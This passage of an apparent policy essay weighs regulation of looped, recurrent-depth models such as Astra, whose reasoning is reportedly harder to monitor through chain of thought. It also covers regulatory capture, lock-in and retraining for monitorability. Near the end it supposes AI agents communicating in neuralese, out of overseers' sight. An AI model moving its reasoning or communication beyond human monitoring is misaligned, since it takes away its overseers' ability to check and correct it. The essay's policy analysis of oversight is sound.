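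A legal limit could also do lasting harm. Like the American reactor rules written for light-water reactors, a law written for today's transformers could discourage other designs, including ones that people can inspect better. Korbak and colleagues want to preserve monitorability, but they warned against committing unconditionally to its current form. They thought it plausible that some training that acts directly on a model's reasoning could make the model much better behaved, even if it weakened monitoring somewhat.

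Achiam goes further, arguing that chain of thought was always too fragile to be a long-term basis for safety and that coordinating everyone around it is a mistake. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a useful method's eventual failure is no reason to break it before a replacement exists. Shavit has the stronger argument for the next few years, because monitoring a model's internal activity directly cannot yet replace monitoring its chain of thought. Achiam's point is a good reason to give any rule an expiry date.

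Regulators could use depth to trigger a review instead. For example, a developer whose model was more than twice as deep as a named reference model would have to let outside experts test the model's monitorability before release. Ordinary models would face no delay, and a new design would remain legal if its developer could show that people can still oversee it. The developer and the regulator would have to agree on a pass mark in advance, as they do in a change control plan for a medical device. That will be hard while OpenAI calls its own measures imperfect.

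### Who supplies the knowledge

An authority that set such a pass mark would rely heavily on the companies it was judging, which would create a risk of regulatory capture. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about this risk in the United States for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favor some goals over others. The channels of influence they mentioned included agenda-setting (15 experts), advocacy (13), the capture of academic research (10), and the management of information (nine).

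The interviews record what 17 experts believed, so they don't measure how often capture occurs. But information management, which about half of them mentioned, fits the Astra case closely. The public learned about the design from a leak, and the company supplied the only figure for its depth and most of the evidence on what caused the decline.

The pool of experts is also small. Pachocki helped write the 2025 request and then defended Astra. Korbak, the request's first author, worked at the UK institute when the paper appeared and at OpenAI when Astra came out, and was among the OpenAI staff who publicly called the fall in monitorability worrying. Such moves spread knowledge, but a government institute may also lose its specialists to the companies it tests.

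None of this meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. No rule on architecture existed for OpenAI to bend, and nobody has shown that the company persuaded an authority not to act. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that OpenAI had earlier worked hard to prevent the kind of legislation Ball wanted. This is evidence of motive and effort, but not that the effort had any effect. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and finding independent funding for research. Either would help officials check a claim such as "within a factor of two".

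### Has lock-in begun?

There is little sign of lock-in to recurrent depth yet. Loops need no special chips, so OpenAI could drop them from its next model, and no rival appears to have announced a leading model that uses them. By the end of September OpenAI was selling always-on agents that run on Astra, but customers depend on what the agents do and would hardly notice if a successor reached the same quality with fewer loops.

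Some evidence also suggests that a loss of monitorability can be reversed. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its answer. It improved monitorability in all three models they tried it on. However, those models had become less monitorable because of how they were trained, not because of extra depth. A model that no longer needs to write out its reasoning might learn to write more informatively, but readers would still have no guarantee that the text contains the steps that matter.

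Developers' habits may change sooner than their hardware. According to draganover, both OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing moving beyond chain-of-thought monitoring. If their safety teams come to rely on other methods, they will have less reason to object to designs that weaken chain-of-thought monitoring, and fewer companies will accept the monitorability tax. Software and engineers' skills would also begin to adapt to looped models.

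Alex Mallen, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, described a possible full lock-in in which groups of AI agents communicate in neuralese because it is more efficient, and going back to agents that reason in ordinary language becomes very costly for companies. Nobody has reported a commercial system that works this way. Astra was released about nineteen months after Geiping's model, and the next step could come faster because the leading developers now know that loops work at full scale. To influence OpenAI's next model, a reporting scheme would have to be running before that model's main training run.
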